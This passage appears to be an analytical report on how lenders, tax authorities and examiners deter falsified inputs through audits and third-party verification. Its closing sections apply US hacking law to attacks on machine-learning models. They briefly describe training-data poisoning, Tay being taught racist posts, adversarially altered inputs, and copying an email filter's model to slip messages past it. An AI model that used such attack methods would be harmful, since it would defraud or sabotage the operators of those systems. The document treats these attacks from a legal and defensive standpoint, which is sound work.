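Real applicants differ in how much they would lose if caught. Suppose that 100 people would each save 0.4 by faking their assets. If caught, 60 of them would lose 4, perhaps because a fraud finding would end their careers, 30 would lose 2, and 10 would lose 1. A detection rate of 10% deters the first 60 people, 20% deters 90, and 40% deters everyone. If each deterred faker is worth 1 to the lender and each percentage point of detection costs 1.5, the lender's net gain is 45 at a rate of 10%, 60 at 20%, and 40 at 40%. The lender does best at 20%, where ten people still fake their assets.

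Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove a general version of this for a lender who must check all applicants at the same rate. The best rate deters the people with the most to lose but not the rest, and eliminating all faking is optimal only as the cost of checking approaches zero. Some remaining fraud therefore doesn't prove that the checks have failed.

This conclusion depends on every faker doing the same harm. The fakers whom the lender tolerates are those with the least to lose, and they probably include professional fraudsters. If the last ten fakers in the example each cost the lender 10 instead of 1, the net gain would be 130 at 40% and 60 at 20%, so full deterrence would be the better policy.

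When the lender can set a separate checking rate for each feature, it should spend its next dollar on the feature where a slightly higher rate would gain it the most by deterring fakers. This may not be the feature that allows the biggest lies. If a huge lie about assets is so profitable that no affordable rate would stop it, the money may deter more people if spent on another feature. If the lender also counts catching a faker as a success, the best rate can rise or fall, because extra checking becomes useful against people it does not deter, but deterring someone it might have caught anyway becomes less valuable.

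All of this requires the lender to know the rents, but the people it deters never reveal what they would otherwise have done, so it has to learn by trying different rates. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti measure how much more the lender loses over $T$ applications than if it had used the best fixed rates from the start. When the rents are spread smoothly and each applicant has only one feature worth faking, this extra loss grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. When rents cluster at particular values, it grows at least as fast as $T^{2/3}$ in the worst case, even with one feature. Over a million applications, the second figure is ten times the first, ignoring constant factors.

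### Sharing out a fixed number of checks

Allocating checks becomes much harder when applicants can switch between features and the lender has a limited checking budget. Suppose each type of applicant can fake either of two features, with a rent of 1 on both and stakes of 2. Deterring them takes 50% detection on both features, because they will switch to either one if its detection rate is lower. A budget of 150 percentage points therefore covers three features. If some applicants can fake income or assets, others assets or job history, and others income or job history, then checking those three features deters all three types. The same budget deters nobody if it is spent on three features and no type's two options are both among them, because every applicant still has an unchecked feature to fake.

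Finding the best set of features is then the same problem as finding which group of points of a given size in a network has the most links inside it. Each feature is a point, and each type of applicant is a link between two points. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee even a good approximation.

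The difficulty disappears if the lender pays for each unit of checking instead of working under a cap, at least when it aims to deter fakers rather than catch them. Checks on different features reinforce one another. For example, checking assets is worth more when the lender also checks income. Under a cap, adding one feature to the plan pushes out another, but a lender who pays per unit can add any checks that are worth their price, and a standard method quickly finds the best plan.

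The problem is also manageable when there are few features, because the lender can then list all the candidate solutions. The hardness result is therefore not a problem for the lender with two fakeable figures. It matters more to a bank with dozens of self-reported fields, a fixed team of investigators and many kinds of fraudster.

An investigator can instead examine everything a person has claimed, as in the model of Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*. They have in mind agencies that score households for help such as housing, partly from official records and partly from the household's own answers. Lying costs nothing except the risk of an audit, and there is no honest way to improve. If the help is worth 1, the fine is $c$ and the chance of an audit is $q$, a household that would otherwise get nothing gains

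$$1-(1+c)\,q$$

by lying. Telling the truth is best once $q\ge 1/(1+c)$. This is the same deterrence condition as before, with a rent of 1 and stakes of $1+c$.

When everyone above a threshold gets the help, the best policy is to audit all suspicious reports at the same rate. A report is suspicious if it passes the threshold but a truthful report from a household with the same official records might not. Every lie that passes the threshold brings the same help, so liars would choose whichever kind the agency audited least. Auditing the whole household also checks every feature at once, so people can't avoid detection by lying about a different feature.

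Even the best audit policy may not stop people from lying. With 10 audits for 40 suspicious reports, each report has a 25% chance of an audit, and telling the truth is the best choice only if the fine is at least three times the value of the help. With a smaller fine, auditing reports with equal probability discourages lying as much as the budget allows, but lying is still the better choice. Without audits, the agency can keep people honest only by ignoring their own answers. This is the same as the earlier defence of blanking out features, which removed most of the home loan model's usefulness in Kireev and colleagues' experiments.

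The agency's problem is harder when the number of places is fixed. If it has 100 flats to give to the highest scorers, the value of a lie depends on what everyone else reports, and finding the best audit policy is NP-hard even with four applicants. But auditing at least a share $1/(1+c)$ of the winners is enough to make truth-telling every applicant's best choice. With a fine of four times the value of a flat ($c = 4$), that means 20 audits. Working out whether any policy could keep everyone truthful with fewer audits is harder still in general, although simulation often gives a good estimate.

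### Accusing honest people

Checks sometimes flag honest applicants. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's simplest model of this, an honest applicant's risk of a false accusation is a fixed fraction of the detection probability. Suppose the fraction is a tenth and, of 1,000 applicants, 700 are good risks who qualify honestly and 300 are bad risks who cannot. Faking costs each of the 300 0.2 and the stakes are 2, so deterring them takes a 40% chance of detection.

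| Detection probability | Bad loans | Honest applicants flagged | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 0 | 700 |
| 20% | 240 | 14 | 746 |
| 39% | 183 | 27 | 790 |
| 40% | 0 | 28 | 972 |
| 100% | 0 | 70 | 930 |

Above 40%, nobody is left to deter, and more checking only harms honest people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti therefore argue that a lender should check only as much as it takes to remove the incentive to fake, not as much as it can afford. Too much checking can also drive good applicants away if their risk of being falsely accused outweighs the value of the loan. With stakes of 20, for instance, it would be irrational for any of the 700 to apply if the detection probability were above 50%.

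The sudden jump at 40% occurs because all 300 bad risks are identical. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also simulated a varied population of 12,000. The best detection probability there was high, at about 80% for the lender and about 75% for welfare, which also counts the harm of false accusations.

Applicants respond only to the product of detection and stakes, so a lender can reach the same deterrence with different combinations of the two. A rent of 0.4 requires 40% detection with stakes of 1, 20% with stakes of 2, or 4% with stakes of 10. Among 1,000 honest applicants, these three policies would produce 40, 20 and 4 false accusations. If the lender bears none of the harm to the people it wrongly accuses, it prefers the severe penalty, because checks cost money and turn away good customers. The economist Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime led to the same prescription.

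Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a planner who cares about the accused would choose more detection and a milder penalty. This result depends on their assumption that the harm of a false accusation grows faster than the stakes, which seems reasonable where a false accusation can ruin someone. If the harm equals half the square of the stakes, the total harm under the three policies is 20, 40 and 200. If it were proportional to the stakes, the total would be 40 in each case, and the planner would favour the severe penalty too, since it requires the fewest checks.

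For harm of $\kappa\Delta^2/2$ per false accusation, the planner's best stakes are

$$\Delta^*=\sqrt{\frac{2(q\alpha+c_a)}{\kappa q\alpha}},$$

where $q$ is now the share of good applicants, $\alpha$ is the fraction that links false accusations to detection, $c_a$ is the cost of certain detection and $\kappa$ is the weight on the harm. The gaming rent does not appear in the formula. If faking becomes more tempting, the planner should raise the detection probability and leave the penalty alone.

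The number of checks can still be quite low when the law caps penalties. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, consider students who report their own scores on a home exam, some of whom the examiner can call in for a supervised test. They require that telling the truth is always best, that truthful students never suffer, and that no grade falls below $-\xi$. Their solution gives everyone a grade of at least $\gamma$ and tests a student who claims a higher score $t$ with probability

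$$\frac{t-\gamma}{t+\xi}.$$

A student caught lying receives a grade of $-\xi$. The testing probabilities make a liar's expected grade exactly $\gamma$ whatever they claim, so there is no point in lying. With $\gamma=0.5$ and no penalty beyond a grade of zero ($\xi=0$), the examiner tests 17% of students who claim 0.6 and 50% of those who claim the top grade of 1. Setting $\xi=1$ reduces these rates to 6% and 25%. Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule meeting their requirements can test fewer students without inflating grades more.

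The paper also applies the formula to the 2013 US tax brackets. If cheats forfeited their whole income but paid no further fine, auditing 30% of people would be enough to make honest reporting the best choice. Capping the tax rate at 25% would lower that to 14.6%, because people would gain less by lying. The result assumes that tests never err, and the paper finds the problem much harder when they do.

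### Lies that are impossible instead of risky

*Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) started the economic study of partially verifiable information. In its model, the claims a person can make are their feasible set, and this set depends on the truth about that person, so someone without a credential may be unable to claim one.

Economists who design decision rules usually rely on the revelation principle, which holds that if a rule achieves some outcome while people lie, another rule achieves the same outcome while everyone tells the truth. Green and Laffont worked out when the principle still holds if some lies are impossible. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) gives an example where it fails, restated here with incomes. Three loan applicants earn 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000,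 and each can exaggerate by at most 10,000. The lender wants to refuse only the first. If it accepts anyone who claims 30,000, the first applicant gets in by exaggerating. If it requires a claim of 40,000, the second applicant gets in by exaggerating but the first cannot, so the lender refuses only the first.

No rule that keeps everyone truthful can do this, because the lies do not chain together. An applicant with 20,000 can pass for one with 30,000, and an applicant with 30,000 can pass for one with 40,000, but an applicant with 20,000 cannot pass for one with 40,000. Zhang and colleagues note that, in their setting, the revelation principle holds exactly when lies chain. When it fails, finding the best rule is NP-hard, even if the lender can only accept or refuse. Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, suggested that Green and Laffont's condition may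 be too restrictive, and studied rules that do not depend on people telling the truth.

The example also shows why a system shouldn't be judged by how many people lie to it. One of the two successful applicants lied, yet the residual loss was zero. Lowering the bar to 20,000 would remove any reason to lie, but it would also result in a bad loan. The high bar does harm honest applicants, however, because someone who earns 30,000 and refuses to exaggerate is denied a loan that she deserves.

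In Green and Laffont's model, a lie is either impossible or free of risk. *Mechanism Design*, a 2012 paper by Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues, instead gives each lie a chance of getting caught that can depend on both the truth and the claim. If every lie carries some chance of detection, however small, a large enough payment for truthful people can make honesty the best choice under any decision rule, because liars risk losing the payment. This is another form of the severe-penalty policy, and it is expensive for whoever has to pay. *Probabilistic Verification in Mechanism Design*, by Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), studies tests in which a person's chance of passing depends on the truth about them. As the tests improve, the most profitable rule changes gradually from the one that is best without verification to the one that is best with complete verification. Improving detection can therefore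 be worthwhile even if it remains far from perfect.

### How far the assumptions hold

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that applicants know the detection probabilities. If the lender keeps them secret, people act on what they believe. An applicant who thinks the lender catches 10% of false asset figures, when it catches 20%, puts the cost of faking at 0.4 and goes ahead. The paper considers only beliefs at or below the true rate, so secrecy can never help the lender in its analysis. In practice, fewer checks would deter people who overestimate the rate. But an attacker who submits many applications can learn the true rate, so a cautious evaluator should use it. This follows the usual advice to assume that the attacker knows the defence.

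Under the assumption of proportional costs, the applicant puts her whole effort into one option. If each further step costs more than the last, she mixes honest improvement with faking. In one of the paper's calculations, costs rise with the square of the change, faking is a third as costly as improving, and the applicant covers three quarters of her shortfall by faking. That share stays the same as checking increases, until detection is likely enough to make her stop faking altogether. With stakes of 1.5, the detection probability needed is 5.4% if she can cover the whole shortfall honestly and about 65% if she can't. Two people who present the same partly false application can therefore require very different amounts of checking.

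Costs can also fall with repetition, as when a forger reuses a template. Later applications then bring a larger net gain than the first, so a rate of checking that deters a first-time forger may not deter an established one.

In the model, the chance of detection doesn't depend on the size of the lie. That suits a check against an employer's payroll, where any mismatch shows, but not a review that looks for implausible figures. *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (2018) gives the example of a GPS logger that is more likely to expose a person the further their reported location is from the true one. This kind of detection encourages people to spread a lie over several features. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti consider a case where the chance of detection rises with the square of the lie and two features are equally easy to fake. If putting the whole lie into one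 feature carries a 40% risk of detection, splitting it evenly carries a 10% risk on each, or 19% in total. With stakes of 2, splitting the lie cuts the expected penalty from 0.8 to 0.38, which could easily make faking worthwhile again.

The number of fakeable features limits how far an attacker can split a lie, because at least one feature must carry an equal share or more. In the paper's simulations, checking remained worthwhile until even large lies usually escaped detection. A lender with many loosely checked fields should still test attacks that make small changes to all of them, because testing only large, single lies will overstate its protection.

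The assumption that people calculate has the most direct evidence against it. For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2023), Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues sent 20,440 small and medium-sized firms letters with varying information about audit probabilities and penalties. Information about audits increased the tax that firms paid. But according to the UCLA Anderson Review, the researchers found no evidence that compliance rose more among firms with a higher audit probability. They concluded that the letters worked through fear, which made firms neglect the probabilities. Doerrenberg, Pfrang and Schmitz reached a different conclusion from a payroll tax experiment in Bulgaria. The additional revenue from warning firms of a high audit probability was 50% greater than that from appealing to their morals, and results from a warning with an ambiguous probability suggested that neglect of probabilities played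 only a minor role.

If loan applicants are like the firms in the first experiment, well-publicised checks could deter many of them at rates far below 15% or 20%, and raising the rate further might achieve little. The calculated rates would then predict ordinary applicants' behaviour poorly. They are a better guide to the behaviour of a fraud ring, which applies often enough to learn the odds of being checked and has money at stake.

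A fraud ring can also try again, whereas each applicant in the model gets only one attempt. Suppose that detection is 40%, each fake costs 0.2, and the ring loses only that application when it is caught. It then needs about 1.7 attempts on average to get a loan worth 1, at a total cost of about 0.33. The lender catches 40% of the fakes but still eventually makes every bad loan, unless it can recognise returning applicants.

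## What happens when a third party supplies or confirms the data

To catch a false figure, a lender needs something to compare it with. Third-party verification supplies a record held by someone other than the applicant, such as an employer or a bank. The record can reach the lender in three ways. The applicant may hand over a document such as a payslip, the lender may ask the employer directly, or the employer may routinely report everyone's pay. Each arrangement leaves the applicant with a different feasible set.

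| Arrangement | False values it rules out | False values it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The person shows a document | Figures for which she can produce no document | Forged documents; genuine ones that give a flattering picture; anything she keeps back |
| The institution asks the source | Figures that contradict the source's own record | A source that lies for her, or that she invented; accounts and debts she never mentioned |
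| The source reports unasked | Leaving out or changing anything the source has reported | Payments outside the reporting system; a report that payer and payee falsified together |

Requiring documents mostly adds the cost of a convincing forgery to an attack, and AI tools are lowering that cost. Checking with the employer makes a forged payslip useless, as long as the lender finds the employer's contact details itself. A phone number on the application form could belong to an accomplice of the applicant.

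A third party's record may also repeat what the person told it. A shopkeeper's tax return contains her own account of her earnings, so a lender that checks her income with the tax office learns only that she told both the same thing. The check can still deter her from lying, because to overstate her earnings by 20,000 she would have to declare the extra 20,000 for tax as well, and pay 5,000 more at a tax rate of 25%.

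Whether a third party must supply a fact or only confirm it depends on whether the fact helps or hurts the person. An applicant with a good income will be willing to prove it, and a blank income field looks suspicious. But an applicant who conceals a debt hands in the same papers as someone who never had one. If she has three debts, she can disclose any of eight combinations, all backed by genuine documents, and she will choose to disclose none. Only a creditor who reports the debt without her help can prevent this. Taxpayers similarly hide income because every sum they leave out saves them money.

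Collusion can defeat all three arrangements, and it is most likely when the third party also gains from the lie. An employer who confirms an inflated salary for a friend's mortgage gains little and takes a risk. But an employer who pays part of the wages in cash may save payroll tax while the worker saves income tax, so both prefer a false report. To deter them, the combined cost and risk to both must outweigh their joint gain.

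### An experiment on Danish taxpayers

Taxation provides good evidence on reports that third parties send unasked, because tax authorities receive them for some kinds of income and not for others. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analysed an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The experiment assigned a random half to a thorough audit and the other half to no audit. The following year, randomly selected people from both halves received letters threatening an audit.

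The audits found almost no tax evasion on income that third parties report, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reports. Third parties report most Danish income, so evasion was modest overall.

The audits measured how much people cheated under the existing checks, because they examined returns already filed. The letters went out before the next return, so they showed how people respond to a greater threat. Both the letters and the earlier audits had significant effects on the income that people reported themselves, but neither affected the income that third parties report.

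The paper's title asks whether people who don't cheat are unwilling or unable. When the threat increased, self-reported income responded. Honest people would have had nothing to correct, so the low evasion on wages probably doesn't just mean that most Danes are honest. Third-party-reported income didn't respond, which suggests that the reports had already left people with little room to lie.

Kleven and colleagues also studied the effect of higher tax rates on evasion, using points in the tax schedule where the rate jumps. A higher rate increases what a person saves by hiding the next krone, and so the gaming rent. Higher rates did increase evasion on self-reported income, but the effect was small compared with their effect on legal tax avoidance. In this setting, at least, who supplied a figure was a better guide to its reliability than how heavily the state taxed it.

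The experiment randomly assigned audits and threats, but not third-party reporting, so it identifies only the effect of audits and threats on self-reported and third-party-reported income. We cannot use the difference in evasion between a builder's takings and a salary to estimate how much evasion would fall if someone began reporting the builder's takings, because the two also differ in other ways, such as how often customers pay in cash.

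Audits can also miss collusion. If an employer and a worker agree to understate a wage, the employer's report matches the worker's return, and an auditor who trusts the report will find nothing wrong. The low evasion rate therefore shows only that people rarely contradict third-party reports, which may themselves be false. *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (2017) adds that random audits cannot measure evasion by the very wealthy, because the samples include too few of them and the audits miss sophisticated schemes.

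### What the American figures add

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) measures misreporting for a whole country, using a figure it calls the net misreporting percentage. If $x_i$ is what person $i$ should have reported and $r_i$ is what they did report, the percentage for a given kind of income is

$$100\times\frac{\sum_i (x_i-r_i)}{\sum_i x_i}.$$

The IRS's *Tax Gap Estimates for Tax Years 2014–2016* (2022) put net misreporting at 1% for wages and 55% for the income of people who run their own unincorporated business, excluding farmers.

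Employers report wages to the IRS and also deduct tax from them, so the 1% reflects both protections. IRS estimates for 2006 help to separate the two. Misreporting was 1% where others report the income and deduct tax, 8% where they report it without deducting tax, and 56% where they report little or nothing. Most of the difference is therefore between income that others report and income that they don't.

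The IRS's most recent estimates, in *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024), put the gross tax gap, the tax that people and companies owe but do not pay voluntarily and on time, at $696 billion. Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, reports much the same contrast as before, with Americans reporting wages with 99% accuracy but misreporting about 55% of income subject to little or no third-party reporting. According to CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*, such income accounts for $179 billion of the $381 billion in tax lost because individuals understated what they owed.

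The IRS says, however, that it projected the 2022 figures largely from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, so the repeated 55% is not independent confirmation. Johnson, a former IRS research official, notes that an update due in autumn 2025 had not appeared, and EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* reports that it was still missing on 17 November 2026.

The official figures show how accurately people report under existing checks, but not how they would respond to different ones, because business owners may differ from employees in their bookkeeping, attitude to risk or honesty. The Danish experiment can show this for audits and threats, because it assigned them at random. Neither source proves that having a third party report a plumber's income would reduce misreporting from 55% to 1%. If hundreds of households pay the plumber, there may be no third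 party who can report the total.

The IRS percentage also counts honest mistakes, which a penalty will not deter. In *Tax Fraud* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, separately estimated the annual loss from fraud at between 116 billion and 304 billion dollars. The wide range reflects how hard it is to tell lies from errors and to count undetected lies. GAO explains in *Tax Gap* that the tax gap does not fully include foreign or illegal activities, digital assets and some corporate tax, because reliable data are lacking.

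### Mortgages that took the borrower's word

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many American lenders offered mortgages that required little or no proof of income, which people in the business called "liar's loans". In *Liar's Loan?*, Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2014) studied all 721,767 loans that one large bank issued between January 2004 and February 2008. About 70% were low-documentation loans, compared with 20% in a leading commercial database of mortgages.

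The bank made some loans itself and got the rest through intermediaries. Correspondents were brokers with a long-term, often exclusive relationship with the bank, while ordinary brokers dealt with many lenders and earned commission. The table shows the share of loans that became delinquent, meaning the borrower fell at least 60 days behind or defaulted more seriously.

| Who arranged the loan | Full documentation | Low documentation | Share of the difference that recorded traits explain |
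|---|---|---|---|
| The bank | 13.2% | 18.0% | 9% |
| A correspondent | 18.9% | 29.3% | 9% |
| A broker | 24.6% | 33.1% | −5% |

Low-documentation loans did worse in every row, although their borrowers looked about as good on the traits that the bank recorded, such as credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Those traits explained almost none of the difference. The negative share means that they predicted slightly better performance for brokers' low-documentation loans than for brokers' fully documented ones. None of the three shares is statistically distinguishable from zero.

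Among fully documented loans, borrowers with higher incomes were less likely to become delinquent. But among brokers' low-documentation loans, those who reported higher incomes were more likely to become delinquent, other recorded traits being equal. A score that had learned from documented loans to reward high incomes would have favoured riskier borrowers when applied to these low-documentation loans.

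Borrowers left the income field blank in 0.8% of fully documented loans, probably through clerical error, and in 9.4% of low-documentation loans. Among brokers' low-documentation loans, a missing income was associated with a 6.0 percentage point higher chance of delinquency. A lender can at least see this omission and treat it as a bad sign, unlike a debt it doesn't know about.

The bank charged very little for the extra risk. On fixed-rate loans, low documentation added 0.24 percentage points to the interest rate, or about $46 a month on a median-sized loan. Jiang and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the bank could pass the risk on to the buyers of its loans. It sold more than 85% of them, which weakened its incentive to check what borrowers said.

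### Estimating how much borrowers exaggerated

Jiang and colleagues did not know the true incomes of low-documentation borrowers, so they predicted them from 138,515 fully documented loans, using credit score, age, sex, ethnicity, neighbourhood and year. They treated any reported income above the prediction as exaggeration. Reported incomes exceeded the predictions by an average of 28.7% (1,830 dollars a month) and a median of 20.0% (753 dollars a month). A simpler comparison with average neighbourhood incomes suggested exaggeration of at least 16% to 19%.

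Borrowers chose their type of loan, which creates a selection problem: those who opted for low documentation may have differed from the others in ways the bank did not record. Jiang and colleagues deal with this by assuming that, among people with the same recorded traits $X$, true income $I^*$ was on average no higher for low-documentation borrowers:

$$\mathbb{E}[I^*\mid X,\text{low documentation}]\le\mathbb{E}[I^*\mid X,\text{full documentation}].$$

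Under this assumption, the predicted income is an upper bound on the average true income, so the estimated exaggeration is a lower bound on the true exaggeration. Jiang and colleagues argue that someone with a high income would want to prove it to get better terms. They exclude the self-employed, who may earn well but have trouble proving it.

The result is sensitive to this assumption. For a group whose reported income is 28.7% above the prediction, the exaggeration would be 17% if their true income were 10% higher than predicted, and 43% if it were 10% lower. Some well-paid people may have chosen low documentation because avoiding the paperwork cost them so little.

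But if the extra income had been real, it should have made borrowers safer. On brokers' low-documentation loans, an increase of one standard deviation in income above the prediction went with a 4.0 percentage point rise in delinquency, while on fully documented loans the same increase went with a fall of 0.51 points. This is good evidence that many of the high incomes were false, but it isn't enough to identify individual liars. The equation explained only 6.9% of the variation in income among documented borrowers, so an income far above the prediction could easily be genuine.

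Most of the 4.0-point increase in delinquency came through the terms of the loan, especially its size. When Jiang and colleagues compared loans on the same terms, the increase was only 1.4 points. Borrowers who exaggerated their income could borrow more, which apparently left many of them with debts they could not afford. Verification might therefore prevent losses even when the lender refuses no one, because it would reduce what some people can borrow.

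Jiang and colleagues conclude that false incomes may explain about half of the difference in delinquency between low-documentation and fully documented loans. They get this by comparing the 4.0 points with a difference of roughly 8 points on brokers' loans. But one standard deviation is only a conventional unit, so the comparison does not show that half the difference would have disappeared if everyone had told the truth.

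### Did the lie cause the default?

Garmaise (2015), in *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, found that significantly more mortgage borrowers reported personal assets just above a round number than just below it, which suggests that some overstated their assets. Borrowers just above the number were almost 25 percentage points more likely to become delinquent than those just below it; the average delinquency rate was 20%. Among borrowers whose assets the lender had not verified, the difference was more than 40 points.

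People just above and just below a round number claim almost the same assets, so the claimed amount cannot explain such a large difference. Selection is still a problem, because someone who stretches a figure may also be careless with money or already in difficulty, and might have defaulted on an honest application too. Both studies are therefore stronger evidence that false figures predict losses than of how many losses verification would have prevented.

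Among brokers' loans, 331 of every 1,000 borrowers became delinquent on low-documentation loans, compared with 246 on fully documented ones. The difference of 85 may overstate or understate how many delinquencies verification would have prevented. It would have prevented fewer if the borrowers who lied about their incomes had qualified on their true incomes and defaulted anyway. It could have prevented more if the lender had turned most of them away.

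The studies also differ on who was responsible for the false incomes. Jiang and colleagues suspect that brokers tolerated or even encouraged them, since brokers earned money by closing deals. Ambrose, Conklin and Yoshida attribute falsification essentially to the individual borrower, and trace most of the extra risk to people who could have proved their income but chose not to. Checking income directly with the employer protects the lender in either case, because neither the borrower nor the broker controls the answer.

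After the crisis, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted the ability-to-repay rule, which requires mortgage lenders to verify a borrower's income and assets with reliable third-party records. Where the rule applies, borrowers can no longer choose a loan that relies on their unverified statements. How much this shrinks the feasible set depends on how the record reaches the lender. If the lender accepts a payslip directly from the borrower, a good forgery may still go undetected.

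Compulsory verification also excludes some true claims. A self-employed person with a good but irregular income may be unable to document all of it, and the lender then has to treat her as poorer than she is. An evaluator should count the good loans lost this way as well as the bad loans avoided.

The rule also makes its own benefit harder to measure, because it removes the unverified loans that would serve as a comparison. Comparing defaults before and after the rule took effect would also capture the effects of changing house prices and other reforms.

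### Comparing verified and unverified features

An operator whose system uses both verified and unverified features can compare them. It can draw a random sample of past applications, including refused ones, establish the true values as well as it can, and calculate how often and by how much each feature was wrong. It should count overstatements and understatements separately, because they cancel out in a net figure like the IRS percentage. Two applicants who misstate their incomes by 10,000 in opposite directions would appear in such a figure to have told the truth.

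The most frequently falsified feature is not necessarily the one that does the most damage, because the model may give it little weight. To measure the damage, the operator can correct one feature at a time and run the model again. Let $r_i$ be the application as submitted and $r_i^{(j)}$ the same application with feature $j$ corrected. The average loss due to false values of that feature is then

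$$V_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(f(r_i),y_i\big)-L\big(f(r_i^{(j)}),y_i\big)\Big].$$

Suppose that, among 1,000 applications, 20 have a false income despite a check with the employer, and 300 have a false asset figure that nobody checked. If correcting the incomes would have prevented eight bad loans and correcting the assets five, the lies about income did more harm even though there were fewer of them. The lender should also measure the effect of correcting both figures together, because an applicant who lied about both might still get a loan if only one were corrected. It has to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid.

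This calculation holds the applications fixed, but people who expect a check may lie about something else or not apply. To measure these responses, the lender can tell a random half of applicants, before they fill in the form, that it will ask their employer to confirm their income. Comparing the two halves avoids the selection problem in the mortgage studies because applicants do not choose their group. Those who withdraw after hearing about the check should stay in the comparison, since their withdrawal is one of the effects being measured.

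If applicants can lie only within the feasible set, the audited loss is a lower bound on the residual loss, apart from chance variation in the sample. If the audited loss is clearly higher than the residual loss that the evaluator calculated, either the search missed a successful attack or applicants are presenting false values that the evaluator thought impossible. The evaluator can tell which from the audited applications, because they contain the false values that applicants used.

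## Limits set by law

Law can limit an attacker in three ways. It can forbid the attack and punish whoever carries it out. It can set rules for how data reaches the system, as the ability-to-repay rule does for a mortgage borrower's income. It can also require the people who make or run the system to protect it.

Only bans and prescribed routes limit the attacker. A ban makes submitting a false input riskier but leaves that input in the feasible set $F(x)$, while a prescribed route removes it, provided that nobody can bypass the route. A duty on the operator typically changes the model, $f$ in the formula for residual loss, and leaves $F(x)$ unchanged. An operator might meet the duty by starting to check incomes with employers, but then the check limits the attacker, and it would do so even if no law required it.

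### Which attacks American hacking law forbids

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) identifies two of its offences as most relevant to attacks on models. One is obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. The other is intentionally damaging a computer by knowingly transmitting a "program, information, code, or command". The access offence carries up to ten years in prison, and victims can also sue.

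*Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) applies the Act to attacks that researchers had already demonstrated. The clearest case is an attacker who intercepts a ready-made model during a download and alters it. As in an ordinary hack, he has accessed something without permission. The same is true of an attacker who makes a model err by exploiting a bug in its underlying software.

The law plausibly covers poisoning, which means corrupting the data that a model learns from. In one experiment, poisoning changed the drug doses of a tenth of patients by 359%. Prosecutors could argue that the poisoned records were transmitted code and that the spoiled model was the damage. The argument is weaker for a system that learns from whatever the public tells it, like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that internet trolls taught to post racist remarks within a day. It is hard to say when ordinary messages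 become malicious, or when such a system counts as damaged.

It is unclear whether the law applies when the attacker only changes what the model reads. Someone might alter the image of a cheque so that a bank's software reads a higher amount, or put stickers on a stop sign to confuse a driverless car. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* suggests that prosecutors could treat the altered image, and even the stickers, as transmitted code, and the bank's lost money as damage.

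That last step looks weak, because the Act defines damage as an impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. The bank has lost money, but its software works as it did before. Two years later, Siva Kumar, who had also worked on the earlier paper, concluded with colleagues that such attacks probably break neither provision. The table gives their view of the main attacks. At the time, appeals courts disagreed about what "exceeding authorized access" meant. On the broad reading, breaking a website's terms of service could be enough, while the narrow reading required the user to get past a technical barrier.

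| Attack | Access offence, narrow reading | Access offence, broad reading | Damage offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the input to get a wrong decision | No | No | No |
| Copying the model by querying it | No | Possible | No |
| Poisoning the training data | No | Possible | Yes |
| Making the model perform a different task | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tampering with a model before delivery | Yes | Yes | Possible |
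| Exploiting a bug in the underlying software | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first row depends on the terms of service that Siva Kumar and colleagues assumed. They adapted Google's, which banned things like reverse engineering but not misleading inputs. Lenders commonly require applicants to tell the truth, so a false loan application might have counted as hacking on the broad reading.

### What later decisions changed

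The Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) settled most of this disagreement. Van Buren, a police sergeant, had used his valid login to look up a license plate for money, against his department's policy. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the record was in a part of the database open to him. Under the Court's "gates-up-or-down" test, a person either can or cannot enter a given part of a system, and the motive for entering is irrelevant. In a footnote, the Court left open whether contracts, as well as technical barriers, can count as gates.

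The decision makes the narrow column of the table the best guide to current law. It also weakens the argument about the cheque, because the Court observed that the Act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms such as corrupted files. An applicant who types a false income into a lender's online form has used a part of the system that is open to everyone.

Other laws may still forbid what she did. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* expects prosecutors to add a charge of wire fraud in the cheque case. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) think that malicious attacks on AI systems are probably already illegal under laws other than the CFAA. Fraud law fits the loan applicant, who lies to get money, but not a vandal with stickers, who gains nothing. An evaluator who wants to count a legal penalty as a limit therefore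 has to check which law applies to that attacker's aim.

The law on copying a model also matters, because a copy lets an attacker test attacks in private. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe two researchers who copied the model behind a commercial email filter, worked out offline how to beat it, and then sent messages that got through. Other researchers reproduced models from several large companies with over 80% accuracy for less than three dollars. Copyright protects a model's code but not what the model does, so a reconstruction is unlikely to infringe copyright. Trade secret law can help only an owner who took reasonable precautions. The usual advice to assume that the attacker knows the model is therefore sound even where the law protects the model.

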